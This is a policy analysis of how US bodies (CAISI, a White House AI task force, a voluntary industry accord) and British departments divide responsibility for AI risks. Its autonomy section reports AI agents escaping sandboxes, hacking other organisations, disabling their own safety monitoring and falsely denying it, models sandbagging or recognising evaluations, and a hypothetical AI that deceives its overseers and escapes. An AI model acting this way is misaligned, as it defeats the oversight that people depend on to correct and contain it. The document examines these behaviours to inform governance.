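CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. The agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under a new name in June 2025, and it got its present name in autumn 2026.

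The first change removed the word "safety" from the centre's name, but the centre (CAISI) kept testing models for national security risks with the developers' consent. Trump's 2025 Action Plan gave it a lead role. Executive Order 14409 was a bigger setback because it didn't mention CAISI and made the NSA's director responsible for judging models' cyber abilities.

In practice the Commerce Department may do more than the order suggests. Citing anonymous sources, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the department manages the voluntary reviews of new models and that these had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. She didn't say which part of the department was involved, though CAISI is the obvious candidate. The NSA could still have the large role that has been reported, if Commerce arranges access and runs some of the tests while the NSA does the secret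 ones.

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. One started in April 2026 and lost the job within days, according to an Associated Press investigation that ABC News carried in November. The next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, is now also CAISI's acting director. These changes came in the months when the government's testers had the most work because of Claude Mythos Preview and its successors.

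The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In June, Senator Budd asked the White House about reports that it had ordered the centre to stop, and by August others in Congress were asking why CAISI's reports on particular AI systems had ceased. The Associated Press compared CAISI with the agency that crashes cars to test their safety, publishes the data and sets national standards. The comparison is useful, but the car agency can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. CAISI can similarly test a released model without asking the developer, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one. Some developers might be more willing to help if the results stay private.

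The August framework for reviewing models before release has prompted a similar argument over secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (9 September 2026), a group of advocates praised the administration's efforts on AI but urged Trump to publish the framework.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on such powerful technology. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre and pointed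 to the Super Intelligence Force instead.

Nobody has reported a case in which the White House changed a finding, so the critics are worried about what might happen. An altered finding would be hard to detect. When CAISI published its work, an outside tester could repeat an evaluation and notice if the official result looked too mild. Without publication or a formal line of reporting for Congress to examine, the public would have to rely on leaks. The two changes are therefore more worrying together than either alone.

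The supporters also have a point, because CAISI has a small budget and no power over other agencies. If the NSA or a weapons laboratory withheld a result, CAISI could only ask again, whereas a White House official could probably get it with a phone call. A written arrangement could keep that benefit and reduce the danger, for example by letting the White House set CAISI's priorities but not edit its results.

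### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on social media on 4 October 2026. Its task, he wrote, was "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" so that America would keep its lead in the technology and all Americans would benefit, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four officials lead it:

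- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department and its chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring and employment policy.

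Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

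None of the four leaders comes from the Energy Department, HHS or CISA. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, pointed out CISA's absence, which is striking because CISA routinely deals with infrastructure operators. The NSA, by contrast, is part of both Michael's department and the intelligence community that Clayton oversees. If the two agencies disagreed about who should handle a new cyber risk, only the NSA would have natural allies among the leaders.

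The choice of leaders is easier to defend if they settle policy and others evaluate the models. Clayton already coordinates intelligence agencies that guard their independence. Kupor comes from Silicon Valley, and his office could help agencies recruit technical staff. But the Force's subjects include biology, and someone who knows how long a vaccine takes to develop would help it set priorities.

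The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that started a 120-day period in which it has to decide how the government should handle AI. The period would end on about 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission the president's council of science advisers to write a report on AI risks. It will cover threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability".

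The third subject is the closest the administration has come to officially listing loss of control as a risk. But it does not commit anyone to act, because the science advisers can only advise.

The White House said no new laws or rules came up at the meeting, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That fits a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited in Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), that the Force would examine AI's risks and opportunities and try to prevent too much regulation.

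The leaders have taken a stricter tone. In the week of the first meeting, they warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The leaders have divided some of the work among themselves. Clayton and the national cyber director, Cairncross, run a working group on an accord that AI companies signed in September. Kupor told Curi that he would begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views. Michael's job, perhaps the most important, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems.

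Michael's system would be the closest the United States has come to the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. As Stan describes it, developers would make the reports, so an outside researcher might still have nowhere to report a risk. The named problems are mostly ones that have already happened, so a test result showing that a model could help make a pathogen would be covered only if it counted among the "other issues". Someone would still need to pass the warning on to HHS.

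The Force can coordinate agencies and advise the president, but nothing public suggests that it can issue rules. Its leaders keep the powers of their own offices, so the FTC, for example, can still act against companies that deceive consumers. Kupor told Curi that the group might eventually recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, though he thought it was too early to know. Such a recommendation would raise the same question as the 2024 proposal about which agency should handle risks that fall outside every agency's remit.

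Reaching any recommendation may be difficult because officials in the administration disagree about oversight. Curi writes that Bessent and Wiles have privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Michael worry that oversight could slow development or that new rules could protect the biggest companies from competition. One of the officials most wary of regulation is therefore building the reporting system, while one of the quiet supporters of oversight is among the people the Force answers to. This could produce a system that both camps accept, or one that involves very little reporting.

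### The accord of September 2026

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan based on independent audits and internal controls. Later reports name SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the signatory in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon are not listed as signatories.

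The accord has no legal force, and Trump has called it "morally binding". In November the administration still hadn't said how it would check what the companies did, as the Associated Press noted. On 3 December the Force's leaders and company representatives agreed on deadlines for four central goals, which "adds heft to the agreement", in the words of a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), gives the dates:

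| What each company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an internal safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire external auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up an independent committee to review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |
| Write standards for its internal controls | End of January 2027 |

The dates are useful because anyone can check whether a company has met them. All four fall before the Force's 120 days end, so its leaders could see which companies complied before advising Trump on whether voluntary promises are enough.

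The order of the deadlines is a little strange, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they write the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The controls are supposed to monitor "key areas", which 凤凰网 notes nobody has fully defined. An auditor who checked only whether employees could steal a model might give a good report to a company whose model had just become much better at biology.

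The companies will also choose their own auditors. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but a regulator sets standards for those auditors and inspects their work. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which reported the new dates on 6 December, does not mention an equivalent regulator for AI auditors. Until one exists, a company can shop around for a lenient auditor.

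Kupor and other officials think the accord is stronger than it looks. They argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law, comparable to ordinary government oversight, Curi reported. The idea is that a board warned in writing can't easily claim ignorance later. If it then misleads investors about the danger, they can sue. The FTC might also act against a company that advertised its commitments and ignored them, since it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception.

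This argument works better for some dangers than for others. Investors may sue if they lose money because a company's model causes a scandal, which gives the board a reason to prevent the scandal. But securities law mainly punishes dishonesty towards investors, so a company could tell them that its model might help terrorists and release it anyway. Lawsuits also take years and usually come after the harm.

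None of the four commitments requires an auditor to send findings to a defender agency. A report that reaches only the board can't help HHS prepare a vaccine or CISA warn a water company. Michael's reporting system could fill this gap if it covered audit findings as well as incidents.

### Comparing the three arrangements

Suppose that in January 2027 CAISI finds that an unreleased model gives real help with producing a dangerous virus. CAISI can tell the developer the same day. Through TRAINS it can ask the NIH and an Energy Department laboratory to check the result, which might take weeks if the right scientists are busy. But nobody on the taskforce can tell HHS to start work on a vaccine. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force could take the finding to Wiles within hours, and Trump could then direct HHS to act, but they would probably have to rely on CAISI and the laboratories to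 know whether it was right.

| | CAISI, the testing centre | TRAINS, the working group | The Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once a developer gives access | Slower, because members must agree and find staff | Fast when the president is interested |
| Expertise | Strong on models, limited on weapons | The broadest of the three | Mostly borrowed |
| Independence | Weaker since it stopped publishing | Some, because several departments see the work | Little, because it answers to the president |
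| Survival so far | Outlasted one change of president under a new name | Outlasted one change of president and grew | No test yet |

The two less prominent bodies do better in the last row. Trump cancelled Biden's order in 2025 and Homeland Security closed its AI safety board that March, but CAISI and TRAINS carried on, though CAISI may have had to drop the word "safety" from its name to survive. One change of president is very little evidence, but the pattern is plausible, because an office that runs tests has staff and contacts that a new administration may want, whereas a president has little reason to keep a predecessor's personal taskforce.

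No statute protects CAISI or TRAINS. The House draft would establish CAISI in law, which would make it much harder to close. The law wouldn't guarantee good leadership or honest results, since the president could still choose people who preferred not to find problems.

Testing a model requires more independence from the White House than deciding how to respond to the results. A tester should report what a model can do even if the answer embarrasses the White House. Deciding how to respond involves trade-offs between safety, cost and competition with China, and voters can hold a president responsible for that decision. The Force's closeness to Trump is therefore reasonable if it settles disputes between agencies, but harmful if it decides what the test results were.

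The administration's case rests on speed and flexibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the accord came out, Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Kupor argues that the technology changes so quickly that fixed rules could soon be out of date and do unintended damage. Events in the six months after Mythos partly support him, since the June order's only measure was hacking ability, and by October the Force's first case was about a model that had acted on its own.

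Critics reply that coordination is worth little if the agencies have lost the people who understand the problem. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for any joint action on AI to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting immediately.

The two sides are partly describing different failures, and CISA had both after Mythos. It lacked access to the model, which a firm instruction from the White House might have secured in a day, and it had lost staff who could not be replaced quickly. A taskforce of senior officials is a good way to fix the access problem, but the money would do more for the staffing problem at CAISI, CISA and the laboratories.

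Michael's reporting system will be useful only if someone answers its messages after the Force's deadline in February. The Defense Department could keep the system, but companies might hesitate to report embarrassing failures to one of their largest customers, and the department blacklisted Anthropic earlier in 2026. CAISI would be a more natural owner, for the same reasons that make it the best candidate for coordinator. It would need more staff, and probably an order that lets it require other agencies to respond.

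## Autonomy and deception: risks that fit no department

The early-warning system that Emil Michael is building for the Super Intelligence Force will have to handle breaches that no person ordered. In 2026 AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' systems and interfered with the controls on them. These cases involve model autonomy and sometimes model deception, and no American department is responsible for dealing with either.

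By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, mostly from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister thought the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

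If the prime minister was right, the delay of about three months did little harm. After a worse breach, the same delay would have kept officials from warning patients or checking whether the agent had left anything behind.

*House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents from both companies escaped from test environments and hacked other firms. OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later described how the agents had coordinated, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

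### Why the usual methods of assignment fail

Governments usually assign a danger to an agency by its cause or its target. Nuclear weapons fall to the Energy Department, and attacks on banks fall to Treasury. A model that acts outside its instructions may be hard to assign either way. The model itself causes the harm, so the NNSA has no smuggled uranium to intercept and the FBI may have no hostile group to arrest. The damage can also occur in any sector, because an agent looking for a password or spare computing power might find it at a hospital, a bank or a foreign ministry.

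The developer is usually the first to respond to a runaway agent. It can cancel the agent's passwords and shut down the copies it controls, perhaps within minutes, while CISA may not know whose model it is. O'Brien and colleagues also gave a role to cloud companies, which can disable a model that spreads like a computer worm. The government has its own tools for most other risks, such as a vaccine programme or a binding directive, but for a runaway agent it mostly has to ask a company to act, and that company may have much to lose from publicity.

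O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that losing control of a technology isn't new. Laboratories guard engineered pathogens because a leak could start an epidemic, and the Stuxnet computer worm infected far more machines than its creators intended. The government keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and registers the laboratories that handle them, but it has no comparable list of dangerous behaviours in AI models.

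Nobody has settled how much autonomy is too much. A tester could measure how long a task a model can finish alone, whether it can copy itself to another computer, or how often it ignores a restriction. These measures may give conflicting results. A very capable model that follows its instructions could be safer than a mediocre one that often ignores them. O'Brien and colleagues designed their system around capabilities, but they suggested that a model's propensity to cause extreme harm might also be worth reporting. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking, so applying it doesn't require deciding how much autonomy is too much.

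### Two kinds of deception

O'Brien and colleagues used "deception" in two senses. When they described the defense gap, they meant model deception, in which a model misleads its own overseers. But when they assigned lead agencies, they grouped deception with persuasion, manipulation and political strategy under CISA. The other agencies assigned to this group included ones that deal with election spending, foreign propaganda and consumer fraud. These agencies are suited to the different problem of people using AI to mislead the public.

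Suppose a foreign government uses a chatbot to write thousands of false posts about where to vote. The model is doing what its user asked. The evidence is on public websites, and election officials and social media companies can respond without examining the model.

By contrast, OpenAI described two cases in October in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The evidence was inside the company, and an investigator would need access to the agent's records and a good understanding of how such models work, which the Federal Election Commission could not contribute.

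The two problems overlap. A model that is good at persuading voters may also be good at persuading the engineers who decide whether to shut it down, so both owners could use the same persuasion tests, though they would still need different powers, contacts and staff.

Model deception is also a particular concern for the people who test models, because it can spoil tests for every other risk. If a model recognises a biology test and deliberately does badly, HHS could conclude that there is nothing to prepare for. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

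A model that suspects it is being tested could behave just as well when it thinks nobody is watching, but the suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026) reported that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, but said that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

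CISA is a poor choice to lead on model deception, though it could help secure the software that monitors agents. CAISI is a better choice because it already tests models and has contacts at the developers. The same team should probably handle autonomy too, since an agent that hides its actions is harder to stop.

### What happened to the "system autonomy" clause

CAISI was once officially assigned to test AI models for autonomy. Biden's Memorandum 25 listed "system autonomy" among the risks that CAISI's unclassified tests should cover. A more specific instruction required CAISI to check, in its first tests of unreleased models, whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other dangerous models.

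Even then, autonomy got less attention than the other risks. No agency had to develop classified tests for it, as the NSA had to for cyber. CAISI was also to write guidance for developers, which had to cover how to measure a model's ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks, but not how to measure autonomy.

If an agency found that a model "could be used to harm public safety", CAISI was to tell the developer. That wording fits misuse by a person better than a model acting on its own. The government would also be warning the company, although the company would often be the first to know if a model escaped. No department had to prepare for a bad result.

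The public text of Trump's Memorandum 11, which replaced Memorandum 25 in June 2026, has no equivalent clause. It mentions autonomy only in an instruction to the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapon systems within 90 days. The closest substitute is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Agencies must make sure the AI they adopt is controllable and give priority to research that helps with this.

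The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the change as bringing testing in-house and making assurance a term of the contract. A contract is a strong tool because the Defense Department can refuse a system that deviates from its instructions. But it covers only what the government buys, not an agent that a company is testing for its own purposes or selling to a bank.

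Another part of Memorandum 11 might help, although it is aimed at theft. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies are to work with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI, for example through joint red-team exercises and more secure data centres. Some of these defences would also make it harder for a model to escape. Horizon thought that DARPA might support work on robustness and control too. Even with better tools, a developer whose agent had escaped would still not know which office to call.

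Nothing on the public record has replaced the autonomy clause, though two unpublished documents, the memorandum's classified annex and the August framework for testing models, could contain something more. The leaked details of the framework are not encouraging. One source summarised its definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean", and Axios reported that it has no process for companies to report real-world incidents publicly.

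### Who stepped in

On 10 August, House Democrats asked the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to explain how their systems had escaped containment during a security test, according to *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026). Their two letters had 51 signatures and called for hearings. The Democrats were in the minority, so they couldn't call official hearings or issue subpoenas themselves.

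In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in response to press reports that agents had carried out a major breach and concealed what they were doing (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026).

The Senate held a hearing on 30 September, where legislators asked researchers and lawyers how to protect government computers and when developers should be liable for harm. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the host was the subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Congress, too, seems to have no obvious committee for the problem. The day before the hearing, Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urged the government to look for systemic failures in order to write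 meaningful regulation.

The FTC has used stronger powers. In mid-October it confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic warned the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

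The FTC can subpoena documents that a company would not volunteer. But it is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, where "deceptive" refers to what a company tells consumers. That power is better suited to a false claim about safeguards than to an unreleased model that hides its actions from its developer. The FTC also has no obvious way to contain an agent, and an investigation may take years.

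On 13 October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for a broader response in a letter to Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds is a Republican who chairs a cybersecurity subcommittee. They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped sandboxes, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

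That number is more than a thousand times the 19 cases OpenAI had published. Both numbers could be accurate, because a company may publish only the cases it considers serious, and the larger number may include many minor ones. Congress has never defined an AI incident, as Axios pointed out, or decided how long an investigation should take and who should conduct it. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether the number of serious incidents is rising.

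Cantwell and Rounds wanted CAISI to develop safety standards faster, with enough money and expertise to keep up with the technology. They also wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and its laboratories to be able to test models independently, with help from qualified outside testers. These steps would make it easier to spot a risky model before release, but someone would still have to warn the victims if a model escaped.

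Trump has mostly relied on the companies to police themselves. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters when the companies signed the September accord, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord left open whether its steps would become law "over time". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the same event that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

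Under the deadlines agreed in December, each company's internal safety team must monitor the company's models, and the company must announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Stan noted that the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. So a team inside each company will soon own the risks of autonomy, but no government agency will.

### One escaped agent under three sets of rules

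Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent in a sandbox. The agent needs more data to finish its task. It finds an old password, logs in to a hospital's scheduling system, copies 2,000 patient records and deletes the evidence of its access. Two days later an engineer at the company notices, but the hospital still doesn't know.

Under Memorandum 25, the engineer's managers could have called CAISI, the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing, though they had no duty to. If CAISI had tested the agent earlier and found it prone to such behaviour, it would have told the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies. But the memorandum contained no procedure for incidents, so CAISI's staff would have had to decide whether to call CISA, the FBI or HHS.

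The 2026 orders don't help much more. The NSA's director might already have judged the model's hacking ability, if the developer had asked, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the developer to report what the model does afterwards. Treasury's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, would accept a report about a flaw in the hospital's software, but an old password may not count as a flaw. Memorandum 11 would matter only if the agent was part of a system for national security use. Once Michael's reporting system exists, the company could use it, and the company's auditors might tell its board.

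Under the 2024 proposal, the developer would have to report the incident to the coordinator by a legal deadline, at least if it revealed a new dual-use capability. The engineer could also report it, with protection from retaliation. The coordinator's own autonomy team would take the lead and alert its working group.

Besides the members common to every group, that group includes only two Treasury offices. They make sense for a model that tries to acquire money, since it would probably have to use banks or payment companies. But the group oddly leaves out HHS, the department responsible for hospitals, which would hear nothing unless the coordinator thought to add it.

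| Rules | Whom the developer must tell | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 25 (2024) | Nobody | Nobody named |
| Public orders of 2026 | Nobody | Nobody named |
| 2024 proposal | The coordinator | The coordinator's autonomy team |

Older rules would apply only if the hospital discovered the breach, which the agent had concealed. The hospital would then have to notify HHS within 60 days. If the incident came to federal attention, the FBI would investigate while CISA helped with repairs. The FBI would trace the attack to a company whose staff had not intended it, and a prosecution would be difficult because federal computer-crime law mainly punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission.

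### Planning for a loss of control

The hospital case is small, and the developer still controls the agent. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a far worse case. It uses a method from planning for terrorism and pandemics, which is to describe a plausible emergency, ask how the government would detect and respond to it, and look for gaps.

In one scenario, a company uses an AI system to automate much of its own AI research. The previous system had made research two to three times faster, and the new one makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that it can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it and can recognise when it is being tested. The safety staff fear that it could soon hack its way out and copy itself to another data centre. The company keeps using it anyway, because it expects a less careful rival to build something similar.

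The system then wins the trust of many employees with useful scientific ideas and helps its supporters argue against colleagues who want stricter controls. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of the danger but focus more on China and on people who misuse AI.

This depends on several disputed assumptions. Wasil and colleagues assumed that AI could greatly speed up AI research, that the most powerful systems would pursue goals, and that methods of control would lag behind. They didn't try to estimate how likely any of this was, and argued that a threat only has to be plausible to deserve a plan. A sceptic could reply that almost anything is plausible and that the government has few AI experts to spare. That objection is weaker against cheap preparations, such as a hotline or an annual exercise,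 which would also help with cases like the Medicare breach. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can leave their test environments and that officials can be slow to find out, though not that the extreme scenario will happen.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including that the government clarify which agency does what in an AI emergency. They also proposed a dedicated unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's security advisers. Written plans would set "red-lines" that trigger a response, which would settle at least some arguments about thresholds before a crisis.

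### Four possible owners

One option is to give these risks a default owner, the role that O'Brien and colleagues gave their coordinator. They compared it to Homeland Security's responsibility for risks that cross infrastructure sectors. This is a sensible start because the coordinator receives every report, so it is likely to notice first if AI agents from two companies are doing the same thing.

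But a coordinator's main job is to pass reports to someone else. Reports on autonomy would go to its own staff, and no other lead agency would be waiting for an answer. O'Brien and colleagues recognised that this would require strong expertise in advanced AI, but their budget had no separate money for an autonomy team. They also set no date for finding a permanent owner, so the temporary arrangement could last for years by default.

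A new agency could have the legal powers that a coordinator lacks. It could place inspectors inside AI companies, an idea that Wasil and colleagues took from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at the plants they oversee. An inspector at the company in the hospital example could have read the agent's records without waiting for a manager to call. But creating the agency would take a long time. Congress has not yet written even CAISI into law, and a new agency would have to recruit many of its experts from CAISI and the developers. It might also be larger than necessary if most incidents turn out to be minor.

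A third approach is to let each affected sector's agency deal with the harm there. HHS would handle harm to a hospital, and Treasury would handle harm to a bank. This requires the least new law, and these agencies know the victims. But they would step in only after the agent had reached their sector. If one agent entered a hospital, a bank and a water company, three agencies might each see a small, puzzling breach, and none of them could shut the agent down. No sector agency would have a reason to act before harm occurred, such as when a test showed that a model could copy itself.

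The fourth is to make developers responsible for reporting incidents and containing their own agents. Developers have the records and the controls, so any other arrangement will depend on them to some extent. Chemical companies already work under a similar rule. If a spill exceeds the quantity the government has set for that substance, they must immediately report it to the National Response Center, one of the clearinghouses that O'Brien and colleagues cited as a precedent. A law on AI agents would need a similar threshold. It could, for example, require a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, however little damage it does, but not when the sandbox blocks the attempt.

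Developers have an incentive to report as little as they can, so a reporting duty would need penalties and protection for whistleblowers. Developers also can't report deception that their own agents have hidden from them. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had made a false denial, but it might have missed a better-hidden one. Someone outside the company would need to examine the agent and its records. The auditors in the September accord could do some of this if their contracts let them look for deception and they had to tell the government what they found.

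A reporting duty and a default owner would work best together. CAISI could receive the reports if it had more staff and a permanent director. Sector agencies would still help the victims, as they do after an ordinary cyberattack. Congress could wait to decide whether to create a new agency until a year or two of reports had shown how often agents escape and how serious the incidents are.

The government could test this arrangement before any law passes. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular emergency drills, and the hospital example would make a reasonable first one. CAISI, CISA, the FBI, HHS and a willing developer could act it out in an afternoon and time how long it takes someone to call the hospital.

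## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan divide the work

The United Kingdom has a rule for deciding who would lead the response if an AI agent hacked a hospital. The government assigns most kinds of emergency to a department in advance, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work for the prime minister, steps in when responsibility is unclear. The European Union has made one regulator responsible for the gravest risks of the largest models. Japan has a small AI safety institute that about ten ministries and agencies share.

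### Britain's lead department rule

The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists the lead departments and explains how they are chosen. The lead is usually the department that already makes policy in the area. A British lead department runs the national response to an incident, whereas an American sector agency only supports the response. The British department also has to identify the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, prepare for it and organise the recovery. The lead can change between stages. For example, when recovery from a flood in England begins, the environment department hands over to the housing department.

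These are the entries that matter most for dual-use AI:

| Emergency | Lead for the response |
|---|---|
| Natural outbreak or accidental laboratory release, in England | Department of Health and Social Care |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Home Office, with exceptions such as attacks on the water supply |
| Disruption of financial services | Treasury |
| Disruption of telecommunications | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
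| Disruption of the water supply, in England | Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs |
| Unclear | Cabinet Office, until the prime minister confirms a lead |

The first two rows of the table would stay the same if an AI model had helped someone design the pathogen. But if an outbreak that first looked natural turned out to be an attack, the lead would pass from the health department to the Home Office, perhaps within a week. The environment department would then take over the recovery in England.

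No single British department leads on cyberattacks. Each handles the disruption in its own sector, with technical help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain has therefore combined in one organisation much of the work that the United States divides between the NSA and CISA. The NCSC can draw on secret intelligence when it advises a hospital, but GCHQ also breaks into foreign networks and faces the same temptation as the NSA to keep a useful flaw secret.

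The lead department manages most crises from its own offices. For the most serious ones, the government activates COBR, its central crisis system, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the response, according to the UK Government's *The Little Amber Book*. Even then, the lead department keeps its role, supplying the expertise and dealing with the main effects, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

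The UK's lead department model worked badly in the COVID-19 pandemic. The health department led on pandemics, but it didn't control schools, borders or the economy. In July 2024 the official COVID-19 inquiry recommended abolishing the model for preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country, and giving that work to the Cabinet Office. The government kept the model but agreed that such risks needed "a stronger and more directive role from the centre", in the words of a progress report from the UK Government (2025).

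The same weakness could appear with AI. If one AI agent broke into a hospital, a bank and a water company, a different department would lead on each breach. The Cabinet Office couldn't force a developer in California to act, but it could see that the breaches were connected.

### AI in the national risk registers

The UK government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious national risks and publishes a public version called the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department, which describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk excluding highly unlikely extremes. The department then estimates how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do. American sector agencies mostly failed to produce such estimates in their first AI risk assessments.

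The 2026 register has 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The register gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, for example, a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score. The register covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that call for an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method.

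The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has an entry on AI that focuses on frontier models. It warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures. Most of its examples concern biased decisions, lost jobs, disinformation, fraud and easier cyberattacks rather than a model that escapes control. The mitigations it lists include the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI.

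Owners of acute risks also have to show how chronic risks such as AI make those acute risks worse. The Home Office should therefore consider AI when it assesses a biological attack, as should whoever owns a cyber risk. This is sensible for dangers that existed before AI, because the existing owner stays responsible and takes the new cause into account. It works less well for loss of control. An AI agent's escape is a sudden event, so it seems to meet the government's definition of an acute risk, but there is no older risk for AI to make worse.

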